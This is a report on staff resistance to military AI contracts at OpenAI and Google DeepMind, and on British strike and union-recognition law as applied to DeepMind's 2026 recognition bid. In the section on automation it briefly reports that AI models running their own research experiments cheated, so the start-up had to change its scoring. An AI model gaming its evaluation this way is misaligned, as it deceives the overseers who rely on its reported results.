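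OpenAI's senior executives sided with the staff against a small board, which could meet the main demand with a single decision about one person. In the disputes over military work, the staff must persuade the executives, and employees disagree with one another about whether the work is wrong. Unlike Alphabet, OpenAI also had little of value besides its people and their models.

### The resignations of 2026

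Caitlin Kalinowski, who had worked on hardware and robotics at OpenAI since November 2024, resigned in early March over the company's Pentagon agreement. She said she was leaving on "principle" (Michigan Public, *OpenAI robotics leader resigns over concerns about Pentagon AI deal*, 2026). She objected mainly to how the company had made the decision. She thought surveillance of Americans without judicial oversight, and lethal weapons that act without human authorisation, "deserved more deliberation than they got" (Nolan). She also said the announcement was rushed and lacked defined guardrails.

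OpenAI confirmed her resignation and said that it had no plans to replace her (TechBriefly (2026)). It later stressed that she was not a researcher and had led only the robotics division's hardware and operations (The Decoder's *OpenAI hardware and robotics leader quits over military deal* (2026)). OpenAI had an obvious motive to play down the loss, but if it really didn't intend to fill her post, her departure did it little harm beyond bad publicity.

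Alex Turner left DeepMind in June, after months of petitioning and lobbying, because Google had signed its own Pentagon contract without any binding limit on autonomous weapons or mass surveillance. In *Why I left Google DeepMind*, he writes that he turned down an approach from OpenAI's safety team and was unemployed. He knew of only one other person who had left over the deal, René Mayrhofer, a senior Android security leader at Google. Mayrhofer also objected to what he saw as Google's retreat from its environmental commitments (eWeek's *Google Security Leader Resigns, Says Company Has ‘Lost Its Moral Compass’* (2026)).

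Andreas Kirsch, a DeepMind research scientist, stayed for five months after the contract and criticised it in public. In the spring he called its restrictions "meaningless weasel words" and said he felt "incredibly ashamed" to be associated with the lab (Nolan 2026, *How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling*). He resigned in early October, giving more technical reasons than Turner had. He told the BBC that current models were "not robust enough" for military and classified use, and that Google had too little oversight to deploy them responsibly in those settings (Mint).

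Sofia Liguori's last day at Google DeepMind was October 20. She objected to Google's involvement in war itself, especially in Gaza, and wrote that she could no longer enter the office without overwhelming disgust (Virgilio's *Italiana Sofia Liguori lascia Google Deepmind per l'uso dell'AI in campo militare* (2026)). Better contract language might have kept Turner at Google but would not have addressed her objection.

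None of these resignations is known to have changed a contract. Liguori's had the clearest effect. Losing an engineer put much less pressure on DeepMind than her publication of its employment terms, which include a lifetime ban on criticising the company. DeepMind is now considering amending that clause for existing staff, according to Steinhorn, and employees told her that the bad publicity may have made managers more cautious with the union's organisers.

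In response to the departing staff, Google says that employees have dedicated channels for raising ethical concerns and that its policies prohibit retaliation. A spokesperson also told Nolan that people in the industry regularly move between companies.

Resigning on principle also hurts the campaigns, because it removes the people most willing to act. Turner had collected signatures, and Liguori had co-organised a demonstration outside the London office. But people who resign can also recruit others. Liguori joined the union effort after a colleague who was leaving for ethical reasons put her in touch with it, according to HR NEWS.

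### Ten stars or a hundred engineers

Turner believed that ten irreplaceable people matter more than a hundred engineers, so he made his campaign depend on Jeff Dean, whose departure, he wrote, "would be a disaster for the company". Events in the summer of 2026 partly tested this view.

On August 5 Dean announced that he was leaving after 27 years, together with three other prominent researchers, Sanjay Ghemawat, Oriol Vinyals and Quoc Le. They were founding a company called Discovery Loop, and Google would invest in it and supply it with cloud computing (Axios' *Google DeepMind CEO Demis Hassabis is stepping aside* (2026)). On the same day Demis Hassabis stepped down as DeepMind's chief executive to become its chairman. Shazeer and Jumper had already left, and Google's next large model, Gemini 3.5 Pro, had missed three release dates.

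Google clearly thinks such people matter. It has given some of them large retention bonuses and stock options that vest sooner than usual. The model's delay is weaker evidence for Turner's view, however. Three DeepMind engineers told Nolan that the delays came from a failure to prioritize coding ability, and one dated this failure to the summer of 2025, long before Shazeer or Dean left. Company sources told Axios that low morale was partly to blame. One engineer described working 60-hour weeks for a long time and said people were burning out. These problems involve the ordinary engineers whom Turner thought Google could do without.

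The departures did not help the campaign against the contract either, and the deal stayed in force. Dean told The New York Times that independence would let him make decisions that were not purely in a company's financial interest, and Turner concedes that no public information connects Dean's exit with the Pentagon. A valuable employee who leaves for other reasons gives management no reason to change a policy. To influence the policy, the employee has to tell management beforehand what would make them stay, and no star employee at Google is known to have done so over the contract. Nobody has tested Turner's claim that a threat from Dean would have persuaded Sundar Pichai, though it may be right.

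The OpenAI revolt is evidence against relying on a few star employees. The board had lost Altman and Brockman, the company's two most prominent executives, by Friday night, but it reversed itself only when almost everyone else threatened to leave too. The nine Google engineers who refused in 2018 to build an isolated system for secure government work are better evidence for Turner's view, since nine people were enough when the company needed them for a particular task.

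Both cases suggest that the number of people who walk out matters less than whether the remaining staff could carry on without them. A few specialists can stall a project that only they understand. Stopping a whole lab takes far more people, because managers can move work between teams. Larger groups are also easier to break up, as Turner recognised, because the company can pay some members to stay.

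### What a research strike would involve

In a research strike, employees refuse to do work that would improve a company's main AI products, but may continue their other duties. Computer Weekly reported in May 2026 that DeepMind staff in several countries were considering such strikes. One employee said that if management ignored the union, "we would discuss doing a research strike", in which staff would stop any work on improving Gemini (The National's *Google workers demand union recognition over AI for Israeli military* (2026)).

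If only research staff went on strike, customers would notice little at first, because the existing model would keep running. The harm would come later, when the next model was weaker or delayed, and it would be worst for a lab already behind its rivals. Staff who work 60-hour weeks to catch up could slow the work considerably just by keeping to ordinary hours. Liguori argues that systems such as Gemini, Claude and ChatGPT need constant maintenance and that their makers "cannot afford strikes". That would be truer of a strike that also stopped maintenance than of one confined to research.

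A partial strike is harder to run than a full one. Strikers have to agree on which tasks improve the product, which is difficult because a safety experiment may also make the model more useful. An experiment that fails for lack of effort looks much like any other failed experiment, so managers may not know who is taking part. This protects individuals but makes it difficult for organisers to prove that a strike is working.

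No frontier lab is publicly known to have had a research strike. The closest DeepMind came to one was Liguori's protest. The day after news broke of Google's Pentagon contract in April, she began what she called a personal sick-out, using sick leave and holiday to stop working (HR NEWS). She later said the staff "should have gone on strike this year". In an interview published on December 1, she said they had "a lot of leverage" but added, "I'm not saying we are close to a strike" (Steinhorn).

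### British strike law

A British union can call a strike without being recognised by the employer, but it must first ballot the members it would call out. At least half of those members must vote, and most of those voting must be in favour. The Employment Rights Act 2025 abolishes the turnout rule once electronic voting begins, which the government scheduled for August 2026 at the earliest. On February 18, 2026, the Act also extended the period in which a union can take industrial action after a successful ballot from six months to 12, and cut the notice it must give the employer of a strike from 14 days to 10 (Crossland Solicitors' *Trade unions and industrial action*). Ten days' notice would give a lab time to hand some of the work to staff in other countries.

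The subject of the strike is a greater obstacle. The Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992 protects strikes only in a trade dispute, which is a dispute between workers and their own employer that is wholly or mainly about matters such as pay, working conditions, duties, discipline or union recognition. A strike to make Google cancel a contract with the Pentagon or Israel would be mainly about what a customer does with the product, so Google could ask a court to stop it and could sue the union.

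The Court of Appeal considered a similar protest in BBC v Hearn (1977). A broadcasting union planned to stop the FA Cup final from reaching viewers in South Africa, in protest at apartheid. The court held that this was not a trade dispute. Lord Denning, one of the judges, suggested that it might have been one if the union had first asked for a contract term excusing its members from such broadcasts. Five years later Lord Cross warned in the House of Lords that a union can't turn an unrelated dispute into a trade dispute just by demanding a new clause.

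DeepMind's staff have demanded recognition and an individual right to refuse projects. Because both demands concern their employment, a strike over either would be on firmer legal ground than one over the contracts. But a judge would look at what the dispute was really about, and Google could quote the organisers' own statements that they want to end military use of its AI. No court has ruled on a strike at an AI lab, so the outcome is uncertain.

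If a strike meets these conditions, it is unfair dismissal to sack someone for joining it. The 2025 Act removed the 12-week limit on this protection. It also protects strikers from lesser penalties, but only those that ministers list in regulations, which were due no earlier than October 2026. That list may matter as much to well-paid researchers as the rule on dismissal, because a company that wants to keep scarce staff is unlikely to sack them but might cut their bonuses or share grants.

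### What weakens the staff's position

A threat to leave is less credible when the employee can't start another job. In 2025, non-compete clauses barred some DeepMind staff, particularly those working on Gemini, from joining a rival for six months after leaving. Some senior researchers had to wait a year on full pay, known as garden leave. A former employee asked, "Who wants to sign you for starting in a year?" and called that "forever in AI". Nando de Freitas, a former DeepMind director who had moved to Microsoft, said that staff wrote to him every week "in despair" over the clauses. Google said that its contracts matched market standards and that it used non-competes selectively to protect its legitimate interests (TechRepublic's *Some AI Talent ‘In Despair’ Reportedly About Google DeepMind’s Noncompete Rules* (2025)).

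British courts enforce such clauses if they are reasonable, but California does not. London staff therefore have less power to threaten a move than colleagues at Google's headquarters, and some have considered relocating for that reason. The clauses mainly prevent a rival from gaining a departing researcher's work. Google still loses that work and pays the researcher during garden leave. The clauses also don't stop someone like Turner, who did not intend to join a rival.

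Ordinary notice periods add a further delay, which gives managers time to hand over the work or make a counter-offer. Employees who leave too soon also forfeit their unvested shares, which the company has promised them. This makes quitting expensive, but rivals can offer them more. Employees told Nolan that colleagues were leaving for labs that had not yet sold shares to the public, in the hope of becoming very rich when they did. Shares can therefore persuade employees to stay or to leave, but do little to help a campaign either way.

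In the longer run, automation may matter most. AI already does much of the labs' coding and a growing share of their research. Kahn describes a test in which the start-up Recursive Superintelligence had AI models propose, run and apply their own experiments on three AI-development tasks. The models set records on all three, including an 18% improvement in processing time across 235 operations, but they were prone to cheating, so the company had to change its scoring. The tasks also had clear goals that were quick to check, and choosing which research to pursue is harder to automate. Still, if a lab needs fewer people for routine work, a strike by those people threatens it less, while the few who direct the AI become more valuable.

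DeepMind organisers reply that this is a reason to unionise now, before companies can claim that AI could replace researchers too. The argument is sound if staff can turn a temporary advantage into a lasting one. Management could withdraw retention bonuses and informal promises once it needed the staff less. Rights written into employment contracts would be harder to take back, but staff need their employer to bargain with their union to negotiate those rights for everyone.

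## How a union wins recognition in Britain

Most recognition in Britain is voluntary, according to *Trade Union Recognition* (2026), a guide for employers by the law firm Lewis Silkin. If an employer refuses, the union can apply to the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) under Schedule A1 of the Trade Union and Labour Relations (Consolidation) Act 1992. A panel of three handles each case, made up of a chair, a member with experience representing employers and a member with experience representing workers.

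The DeepMind unions applied on November 12, 2026 (Bot Mutiny's *Google DeepMind Staff Seek UK Union Ballot* (2026)), so the rules for applications received since October 30 govern their case. The CAC explains these rules in its guide, *Statutory Recognition*. The time limits for a contested case add up to about 110 working days, or five months, from the request to the end of voting, but the panel can extend most of them.

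| Stage | Standard limit in working days | What can stop the union |
|---|---|---|
| Written request | 10 for the employer to answer | A defective request |
| Talks, if the employer offers them | 20 | Rejecting or ignoring an offer of help from Acas |
| Acceptance by the CAC | 10 | Failing any of the CAC's tests |
| Settling the bargaining unit | 20 to agree, then 10 for the CAC to decide | Nothing, since the CAC must choose a unit if the two sides can't agree |
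| Retesting a changed unit | 10 | Too few members in the new unit, or a rival union there |
| Ballot | 10 days' notice, then 20 to hold the vote | Failing to win a majority of the votes |
| Bargaining method | 30 to agree alone, then 20 with the CAC's help | Nothing, since the CAC imposes a method if talks fail |

### The request and the talks

The union first writes to the employer to request recognition. Its letter must identify the union and the bargaining unit, and state that the request is made under Schedule A1. If the employer agrees, the union is recognised and the CAC isn't involved. If the employer refuses or doesn't reply within 10 working days, the union can apply to the CAC.

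The employer can also decline the request but offer to negotiate, which gives the two sides another 20 working days, or longer if both agree. Google gave this answer in May 2026 and proposed talks through Acas, the public conciliation service (Reuters, *Google rejects UK union recognition but offers talks via conciliation body*, 2026). The union can't apply to the CAC if the employer proposes using Acas within 10 working days of offering to negotiate and the union rejects the proposal or doesn't respond within another 10 working days.

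Acas does not tell the CAC anything it hears in confidence, so either side can explore a compromise without weakening its later case. But the union's application must describe the bargaining unit exactly as its original letter did, unless the employer agreed to a different one. If the union changes the unit during the talks without the employer's agreement, it must start again with a new request.

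### The tests for accepting an application

Once the CAC has the application, the employer has five working days to respond and to list everyone who was in the bargaining unit on the day the application arrived. The union learns only the number of workers on the list and their job categories. If the employer disputes the union's membership figures, a CAC official compares this list with the union's own and reports only the totals, so the employer doesn't find out who has joined.

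The panel then checks that:

- the union has a certificate of independence, which shows that no employer controls it
- the employer and any associated companies have at least 21 workers
- at least 10% of the workers in the unit belong to the union
- no other union already bargains for anyone in the unit
- no competing application covers any of the same workers
- the CAC has not accepted an application from the same union for substantially the same unit in the past three years
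- unions that apply together will cooperate, and will negotiate jointly if the employer wants them to

A union that fails one of these tests can apply again as soon as it has fixed the problem. But once the CAC accepts an application, the union can't make another for the same unit for three years, even if it withdraws. A union that doubts it has enough support therefore has a strong reason to withdraw before the CAC accepts its application.

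Most applications pass this stage. They did so in the year to March 2026 and in earlier years, when the rules were stricter than they are now (Central Arbitration Committee, *2025/26 Annual Report*, 2026).

### When a rival union blocks the application

An existing recognition agreement blocks a new application even if it covers only one worker in the proposed unit. The agreement doesn't have to cover pay, and the union that holds it doesn't have to be independent. A union can still apply if the existing agreement is its own and leaves out pay, hours or holidays. In May, Google told Fortune that no union had recognition at DeepMind or Google UK, so this obstacle did not exist there.

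Employers could once exploit this rule by quickly recognising a friendly staff association after an independent union requested recognition, which blocked the union's application. *Trade union requirements*, a government summary, lists the closing of this loophole among the changes of April 2026. The independent union must still apply within 20 working days of the employer's deadline to answer or, if there were talks, of the day they ended.

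The change doesn't apply to independent rival unions. Before the CAC accepts an application, an employer could still block it by recognising such a union for even one worker in the unit. The employer would then have to bargain with that union, so this makes sense only if it finds the rival easier to deal with than the applicant.

Two unions can also block each other by applying separately for overlapping units. If only one has 10% membership in its unit, the CAC considers that union's application. If both do, it must reject both applications. The Communication Workers Union and Unite avoided this problem at DeepMind by applying together.

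### Settling the bargaining unit

If the two sides haven't agreed on the unit, the panel gives them 20 working days to agree. The employer must tell the union which kinds of workers are in the proposed unit, where they work and roughly how many there are at each site. If there is still no agreement, the panel decides whether the union's unit is appropriate, and must choose another if it isn't.

The panel gives most weight to whether the bargaining unit is compatible with effective management. It also considers both sides' views, existing bargaining arrangements, the workers' characteristics and locations, and the wish to avoid small, fragmented units, but only where these do not conflict with that priority. Lewis Silkin explains that this stops a union from choosing a small group of supporters just to pass the membership test.

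An employer can use the same stage to argue for a larger unit in which the union is weaker. A union with 150 members in a unit of 1,200 passes the 10% test. If the panel enlarged the unit to 3,000 and none of the additional workers were members, only 5% of the unit would be in the union, and the application would fail. The union could not apply for the original unit again for three years, but it could apply for the larger one once it had enough members.

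The Central Arbitration Committee's *Validity Decision* (2026) describes an ordinary case. The transport union RMT applied on May 8, 2026 to represent staff at Telent, a company that maintains communications equipment for London's transport network. The panel accepted the application a month later, and the two sides then agreed on a different bargaining unit. An official compared Telent's list of 61 workers with the union's list and found 21 members, or 34%. On July 30, almost 12 weeks after RMT applied, the panel ruled that the application could continue. The standard limits for those stages total eight weeks.

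### Campaigning during the application

A union that wants access to the workers must ask for it within five working days of the CAC accepting its application. If the employer and union don't agree on terms, the CAC sets them. A revised code of practice provides for meetings of at least 45 minutes, at least once every five working days (Chapman (2026), in *Employment Rights Act*). The union can also pay an independent person to send material to workers' homes, but the union doesn't see the addresses.

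Once the application is accepted, the law bars both sides from using "unfair practices" to influence the result. These include dismissing or threatening workers, paying them to vote a certain way and pressing them to reveal how they will vote. Arguing against recognition is not one of them. Ordinary performance reviews and disciplinary action don't generally count either, unless the employer uses them to disrupt the application.

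The CAC no longer has to find that an unfair practice affected anyone's vote before it upholds a complaint. It can then order the offender to put things right, or order a new ballot. The CAC can recognise the union without a vote if the employer disobeys, or end the union's application if the union does.

### Recognition with or without a ballot

If more than half the workers in the unit are union members, which means at least 601 in a unit of 1,200, the CAC normally recognises the union without a ballot. But it must hold one in any of three circumstances:

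- the panel thinks a ballot would be good for industrial relations
- a significant number of members credibly tell the CAC that they don't want the union to bargain for them
- the way people joined, or how long they have belonged, casts doubt on whether members want recognition

Members who oppose recognition can write to the CAC without the panel, the employer or the union learning their names.

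If there are fewer members, the CAC gives notice of a secret ballot. For the next 10 working days, the union can withdraw, or the two sides can reach an agreement and jointly stop the process. An independent body then runs the ballot at the workplace, by post, or both, and the union and employer split the cost. The government plans to introduce electronic voting in recognition ballots in 2027, according to Womble Bond Dickinson's *Simplification Of The Trade Union Recognition Process* (2026).

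Only people who were in the bargaining unit when the CAC received the application can vote. Thompsons' *Trade Union Recognition*, from a law firm that acts for unions, explains that this stops an employer from hiring staff to dilute the union's support. The rule matters at a fast-growing lab because new recruits cannot vote on a union that may soon bargain for them. A supporter who resigns before the ballot also loses their vote.

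The union wins if it gets a majority of the votes. If it loses, it can't apply for the same unit for three years. If the union wins a ballot, the employer or any worker in the unit must wait three years before asking the CAC to end recognition, which requires another ballot. If the union won without a ballot, only the employer can use the equivalent procedure, and the CAC hears the employer's case only if fewer than half the workers in the unit are union members.

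### What changed in April 2026

The Employment Rights Act 2025 removed two requirements for recognition on April 6, 2026. A union no longer has to show, with a petition or similar evidence, that most workers in the unit are likely to support recognition. It also no longer needs yes votes from 40% of the whole unit to win a ballot (*New changes due to the Employment Rights Act 2025*, a 2026 government notice).

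The effect is easiest to see in a unit of 1,200 where 700 people vote, 360 for recognition and 340 against.

| Requirement | Before April 6, 2026 | Since April 6, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Members needed to apply | 120 | 120 |
| Evidence of likely majority support | Required | Not required |
| Yes votes needed, with 700 voting | 480 | 351 |
| Result of a 360 to 340 vote | Union loses | Union wins |

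Under the old rule, the union would have needed almost 69% of those voting, because not voting had the same effect as voting no. Under the new rule, it wins with the support of 30% of the unit. Penningtons' *Trade union law changes from April 2026*, written for employers, predicts that more unions will win in workplaces where they have moderate but not necessarily majority support. An employer can fairly object that the union would then bargain for many people who never chose it, but the old rule would have let the 28% who voted against block recognition.

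The Act also lets ministers lower the 10% membership test to as little as 2%, which would be 24 people in a unit of 1,200, but they have not done so. In August, *UK Employment Rights Act 2025* (Rowlands, Bracebridge and colleagues, 2026) said that the threshold would come down. On November 24, Lewis Silkin reported that it was still 10% and that nobody yet knew whether or when it would change.

The CAC has received an average of nearly 60 recognition applications a year since 1999, and Womble Bond Dickinson expects the number to rise. Because most applications already passed the acceptance stage, dropping the requirement to prove likely support probably matters most to unions that would not previously have applied. The firm also expects some employers to set up staff forums in the hope that workers will feel less need for a union.

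### The limit to pay, hours and holidays

After recognition, the two sides have to agree on how they will negotiate. If they can't, even with the CAC's help, the panel imposes a method based on a model that Parliament has approved. The method is legally binding unless both sides agree otherwise. A court can order an employer to follow it, and an employer that ignores the order is in contempt of court.

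The imposed bargaining method covers only pay, hours and holidays. A court could make Google attend a meeting about salaries, but not one about its contract with the Pentagon. Google described the unions' request in the same terms in May, when it said it had declined to "bargain collectively on pay, hours and holiday" (Alliance News' *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks* (2026)).

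If the employer agrees to bargain more widely, a collective agreement can legally cover working conditions, recruitment, dismissal, discipline and the "allocation of work or duties", among other matters, according to Lewis Silkin. A right to refuse certain projects would fit under allocation of work. An ethics oversight body fits the list less easily, but the recognition procedure does not prevent an employer from agreeing to one. The best time for the employer to offer wider bargaining in exchange for a settlement is before the ballot, when it can still avoid a vote it might lose.

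Most voluntary agreements are binding "in honour only", so if the employer breaks one, the union's last resort is industrial action, not legal action. However, a term of the agreement can become part of each employee's contract, often because the contract expressly says so, and the employee can then enforce it personally. A researcher with a contractual right to refuse military work would therefore be better protected than one who relied only on an agreement between Google and the union.

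Recognition also brings duties to inform and consult the union. An employer must consult it over collective redundancies and transfers of staff to another company. If the union asks, the employer must also consult it about health and safety, training and equality. These duties could matter a lot if a lab started replacing staff with AI. None of them covers what customers do with a model, and an employer that has consulted the union can still proceed over its objections.

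A recognised union can also request information it needs for bargaining and ask the CAC to order the employer to disclose it. This would help the union get pay data, but a union that bargains only over pay, hours and holidays would struggle to show that it needed to see a military contract.

Staff have some rights to be consulted even without union recognition. A European works council represents a company's employees across several countries. Google's includes staff in Britain, according to the union federation UNI Europa. Management must inform and consult the council on decisions that affect employees' interests, but does not have to negotiate an agreement with it.

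### Access to the workplace

On October 30, 2026, independent unions gained a right to enter workplaces and contact staff online, whether or not they are seeking recognition. The right applies to employers with more than 20 employees (Hogan Lovells). A union doesn't need any members at the workplace (Osborne Clarke, *Regulatory Outlook*), so it can use this access to recruit its first ones.

To request access, the union sends the employer a standard form, and the employer has 15 working days to respond. The two sides then have 25 working days to negotiate, after which the union can ask the CAC to decide. An access agreement lasts up to two years. The model terms include weekly in-person meetings, which the employer may not record or attend. The union can use them to recruit and organise, but not to plan a strike. Either side can be fined up to £75,000 for a first breach of the agreement,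 £150,000 for a second and £500,000 for a third. Even the largest fine is trivial for Google, so bad publicity is probably the greater deterrent.

Google reached an access agreement with Prospect, a union with many members in science and technology. Prospect announced it on November 2, three days after the right took effect and long before the CAC could have imposed an agreement. Prospect can now talk to Google's staff in person and online, and hold sessions on union membership at offices including the one at King's Cross in London. Google has more than 7,000 employees in Britain (Stan (2026), in *Google opens its UK offices to union recruiters*).

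Google said it had made its access agreement with Prospect "to comply with the new UK workplace legislation" while keeping the "respectful, direct dialogue" of its culture (Kelly, 2026, *Prospect union secures access agreement with Google in latest big tech win*). Meta had signed a similar agreement with the union in September, covering about 5,000 staff, before the law required it to. Prospect's general secretary, Mike Clancy, praised Meta for not waiting (Kelly, *Prospect union strikes deal with Meta*).

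The agreement lets Prospect make its case to Google's staff but does not oblige Google to negotiate. Prospect hopes to recruit enough members to seek recognition later, and wants a say over pay, flexible working and how Google introduces AI. The CAC could make Google bargain over pay and hours, but Prospect would need Google's agreement to have a say over the introduction of AI.

The agreement does not cover DeepMind. UA.News' *Google to grant union access to 7,000 employees*, which summarises a Guardian report, says a separate arrangement is expected there. The CAC can refuse an access request that includes workers already covered by a recognition application (CMS's *Trade union access rights*). DeepMind's application is under way, so its unions have a better chance of reaching staff through the recognition procedure's own access rules.

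## The recognition bid at Google DeepMind

DeepMind's staff asked for limits on military work before they sought a union. In May 2024 nearly 200 of them, about 5% of the lab, signed an internal letter, which TIME reported that August. They wanted DeepMind's leaders to cut off military customers and create a body to keep such customers out in future. In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that about 300 London staff were seeking to join the Communication Workers Union (CWU). The CWU traditionally represents postal and telecoms workers, but it also has a branch for technology staff, United Tech and Allied Workers (UTAW).

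Between the letter and the Financial Times report, Google dropped its pledge on weapons and surveillance. WIRED dates the union drive to that decision, according to Bot Mutiny. The organisers have different motives. Two of them told Steinhorn that much of the impetus came from the Israeli military's use of DeepMind's technology in Gaza. One had joined because AI helps authoritarian governments in general, and counted the current US government among them.

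A software developer at DeepMind told The National that management had ignored two petitions, each with hundreds of signatures. The developer said that staff who raised the subject at company meetings got "non-answers" prepared by the communications team.

### The earlier campaign at Google UK

The CWU and Unite, one of Britain's largest unions, ran a separate campaign among Google's staff across the UK. Unite's *Campaign for union recognition at Google launched* lists workplace grievances: the mass layoffs of 2023, repeated reorganisations, and concerns about pay, performance reviews and disciplinary procedures. It does not mention military contracts.

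The old rules still required evidence of likely majority support, so the organisers collected signatures. Unite's *Petition in Support of Union Recognition at Google UK* asked for bargaining over pay, hours and holidays, and promised signers that Google would not receive their names.

The unions had applied by November 21, 2025, when the Central Arbitration Committee (CAC) opened a public page on the case. That page, *CAC Outcome* (2025), lists a progress document but no panel decision. Judging by Google's statement to Fortune, the application had not led to recognition by May 2026. It is unclear whether the unions had withdrawn it, the CAC had rejected it, or the case was still open.

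If the CAC accepted the 2025 application, the three-year bar on repeat applications could affect DeepMind. The Google-wide campaign's FAQ refers to "bargaining units" in the plural, so that application may have covered only some of Google's UK staff. The unions presumably believe it does not block their new application.

### The members' vote and Google's refusal

In spring 2026, CWU members at DeepMind voted to seek recognition, with 98% in favour. Engadget's *Google’s Pentagon AI deal reportedly drove the DeepMind team to unionize*, which draws on the Guardian, puts the vote in April, when staff were reading reports that Google was close to a Pentagon deal. Staff cited the "capricious Iran war" and the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic as evidence that the Pentagon was "not a responsible partner". CWU's own statement, *Google AI Workers to Enter Union Recognition Talks* (2026), puts the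 vote in early May.

Google was right to say that "there has been no vote to unionize", as reported in Mint's *Why Google DeepMind workers in UK are trying to unionise*, although many headlines announced that DeepMind's workers had voted to do so. Only people who had already joined the CWU took part, and one would expect them to want their union recognised. The CWU's statement gives the percentage but not the number of members, so the result is weak evidence of what other staff want.

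In a letter dated May 5, John Chadfield, the CWU's national officer for technology, asked Debbie Weinstein, the head of Google UK, to recognise the CWU and Unite jointly. He wrote that he hoped the unions would not need the statutory procedure. Google replied on May 19, the last of the ten working days it had to answer. It declined voluntary recognition but offered talks through Acas.

The day after this reply, the CWU announced a "historic first" and predicted that the talks would lead to a formal ballot. The same day, Google described meeting through Acas as "a standard next step", according to LBC's *Google agrees to talks with UK DeepMind staff over calls to unionise*. Management had also told staff by email that the talks could lead within a few months to a formal vote open to every eligible employee, according to tportal, citing the Guardian.

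### Six months of talks

The standard period for talks would have ended in mid-June, but the unions did not apply to the CAC until November 12. The delay gave them time to recruit members and brought their application under the rules that took effect on October 30. Those rules keep new hires out of the vote and let the unions meet staff once the CAC accepts the application, instead of only at the ballot stage. Neither union has said publicly whether it chose the date for this reason.

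The CWU and Google disagree about how the talks went. Chadfield told WIRED that management had "refused to come to the table" and had left the matter to its human resources and labour relations staff, who treated it as a "box-ticking exercise". Tom Hewett, a spokesperson for Google DeepMind, said the company had "acted in good faith from the outset" and had communicated openly with employees and the unions throughout.

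Chadfield's complaint makes more sense as one about whom Google sent to meetings, and what they had authority to discuss, than as a claim that Google refused to meet. Bot Mutiny describes a series of meetings between employees, the unions and company representatives. The unions had formally asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, and human resources staff are the obvious people to handle such a request. But they could not have settled anything about the Pentagon contract, so employees who came to discuss it had good reason to feel ignored.

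### Where the application stands

By early December 2026, nobody had reported that the CAC had accepted the application or ordered a ballot. Steinhorn wrote on December 1 that the staff would vote "soon", but gave no date. On the day of the application, the organisers emailed all of DeepMind's UK staff, urging them to take part in a ballot they expected in the coming months. A vote is therefore likely but not certain.

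The CAC's standard period for deciding whether to accept the application ended on November 26, though the panel can extend it. If the panel accepted the application around then and the two sides quickly agreed on the bargaining unit, voting could finish by mid-January 2027. If they used all the time allowed for settling the unit, voting could last until late February, or early March if the panel chose a different unit and had to retest the unions' membership.

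The application could also end without a vote. In the year to March 2026, the Central Arbitration Committee held 11 recognition ballots and recognised unions without a ballot in 16 cases. In another 19 cases, the employer and the union reached a voluntary agreement during the process. The DeepMind organisers have talked about turnout, which suggests that they lack the majority membership that would normally let them skip a ballot.

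Sources also disagree about the size of the unit. Steinhorn gives 1,200, which is consistent with Computer Weekly's "at least 1,000" and the CWU's "over 1,000". Bot Mutiny reports roughly 1,000 people in "product-focused roles". Steinhorn seems to be counting the whole London office, so the unit may be about 1,000 people within an office of 1,200.

In the smaller unit, the unions would need 100 members rather than 120 to apply, and 501 rather than 601 to seek recognition without a ballot. The staff list Google gives the CAC should settle how many people the unit contains.

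The phrase "product-focused roles" could cause a separate dispute, because research at DeepMind often ends up in Gemini and it isn't obvious which scientists have such a role. If Google disputes who belongs in the bargaining unit, the CAC panel will decide. In the year to March 2026, the CAC had to settle the bargaining unit in 13 cases and accepted the union's version in nine.

### What the staff want and what the law can reach

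The unions formally asked to bargain over pay, hours and holidays, but the staff's four published demands concern ethics and military work. Recognition through the Central Arbitration Committee would not oblige Google to negotiate over any of those four demands.

| Demand | Can the CAC make Google negotiate? | What would achieve it? |
|---|---|---|
| Recognition of the CWU and Unite | The CAC can impose recognition itself | A voluntary agreement, a ballot win or majority membership |
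| Bargaining over pay, hours and holidays | Yes | Recognition, though Google need not accept any proposal |
| A right to refuse projects | No | A wider collective agreement or a change to employment contracts |
| An independent ethics oversight body | No | Google's consent, possibly in a wider collective agreement |
| Restoring the 2018 pledge | No | A decision by Google's management |
| Ending US and Israeli military use | No | A decision by Google's management to end or change its contracts |

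The right to refuse is the most promising of the four for a union, because it concerns what an employee can be told to do. The organisers told Steinhorn they want it in a collective agreement. They particularly want the right to withdraw from work on technology that lets militaries automate killing without restraint, or that could help governments kill civilians indiscriminately or conduct surveillance.

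Restoring the pledge might achieve less than it appears to. According to Engadget, staff want Google to promise not to develop technology "whose primary purpose is to cause harm or injury to people". Gemini's primary purpose is not to injure anyone, so Google could make that promise and keep supplying Gemini to the Pentagon. This is probably why the organisers also demand an end to military use.

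### The argument over scope

DeepMind argues that the choice of contracts and technologies falls outside collective bargaining. LBC similarly reported that business strategy and corporate governance are "out of scope".

The organisers rely on bargaining power to get past those limits. The developer who spoke to The National said recognition would let staff raise concerns formally in negotiations, and that they would consider direct action if management ignored them. In their November email, the organisers told colleagues they wanted "a say in how AI is developed and deployed". WIRED reported that if they win recognition, they intend to demand that Google withdraw from its contracts with the US and Israeli militaries.

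DeepMind is right about what the CAC can compel, so staff would have to pressure Google into wider talks themselves. Their position is weak because many colleagues might support a union to negotiate their pay but not a strike over military contracts.

Google also has a reason to let the CAC impose recognition if it expects to lose. Under a voluntary agreement, it might have to bargain over more subjects than imposed recognition would require. The disadvantage is a public campaign in which staff repeatedly discuss Google's military work.

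### How the two sides have behaved

Employees told Steinhorn that DeepMind first tried to discourage support by arguing that unions were undemocratic. She thinks the argument failed because unions exist to negotiate for large groups of people.

In its May email, Google told employees that it respected their right to choose whether to join a union, and that their choice would not affect how it treated them. Staff who speak to reporters still do so anonymously, and one of WIRED's sources cited fear of backlash. The organisers drew some inspiration from a Serbian student movement that deliberately had no leader. This approach makes it harder for an employer to single anyone out, but it leaves Chadfield, who does not work at DeepMind, as the campaign's most visible spokesman.

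The evidence that Google limits internal discussion is mixed. Alex Turner understood that the company discouraged organising in large chat channels, but the union's supporters were able to email all UK staff. In October, dozens of British staff used an internal messaging platform to discuss a contract clause that banned them from criticising Google for life. IBTimes UK's *Google Researchers Protest Lifetime Gag They Say Could Silence Criticism* reports that an executive replied on October 30, promising not to enforce the clause against people who leave. Staff could evidently criticise their contracts inside the company, but the clause may have made some afraid to campaign in public.

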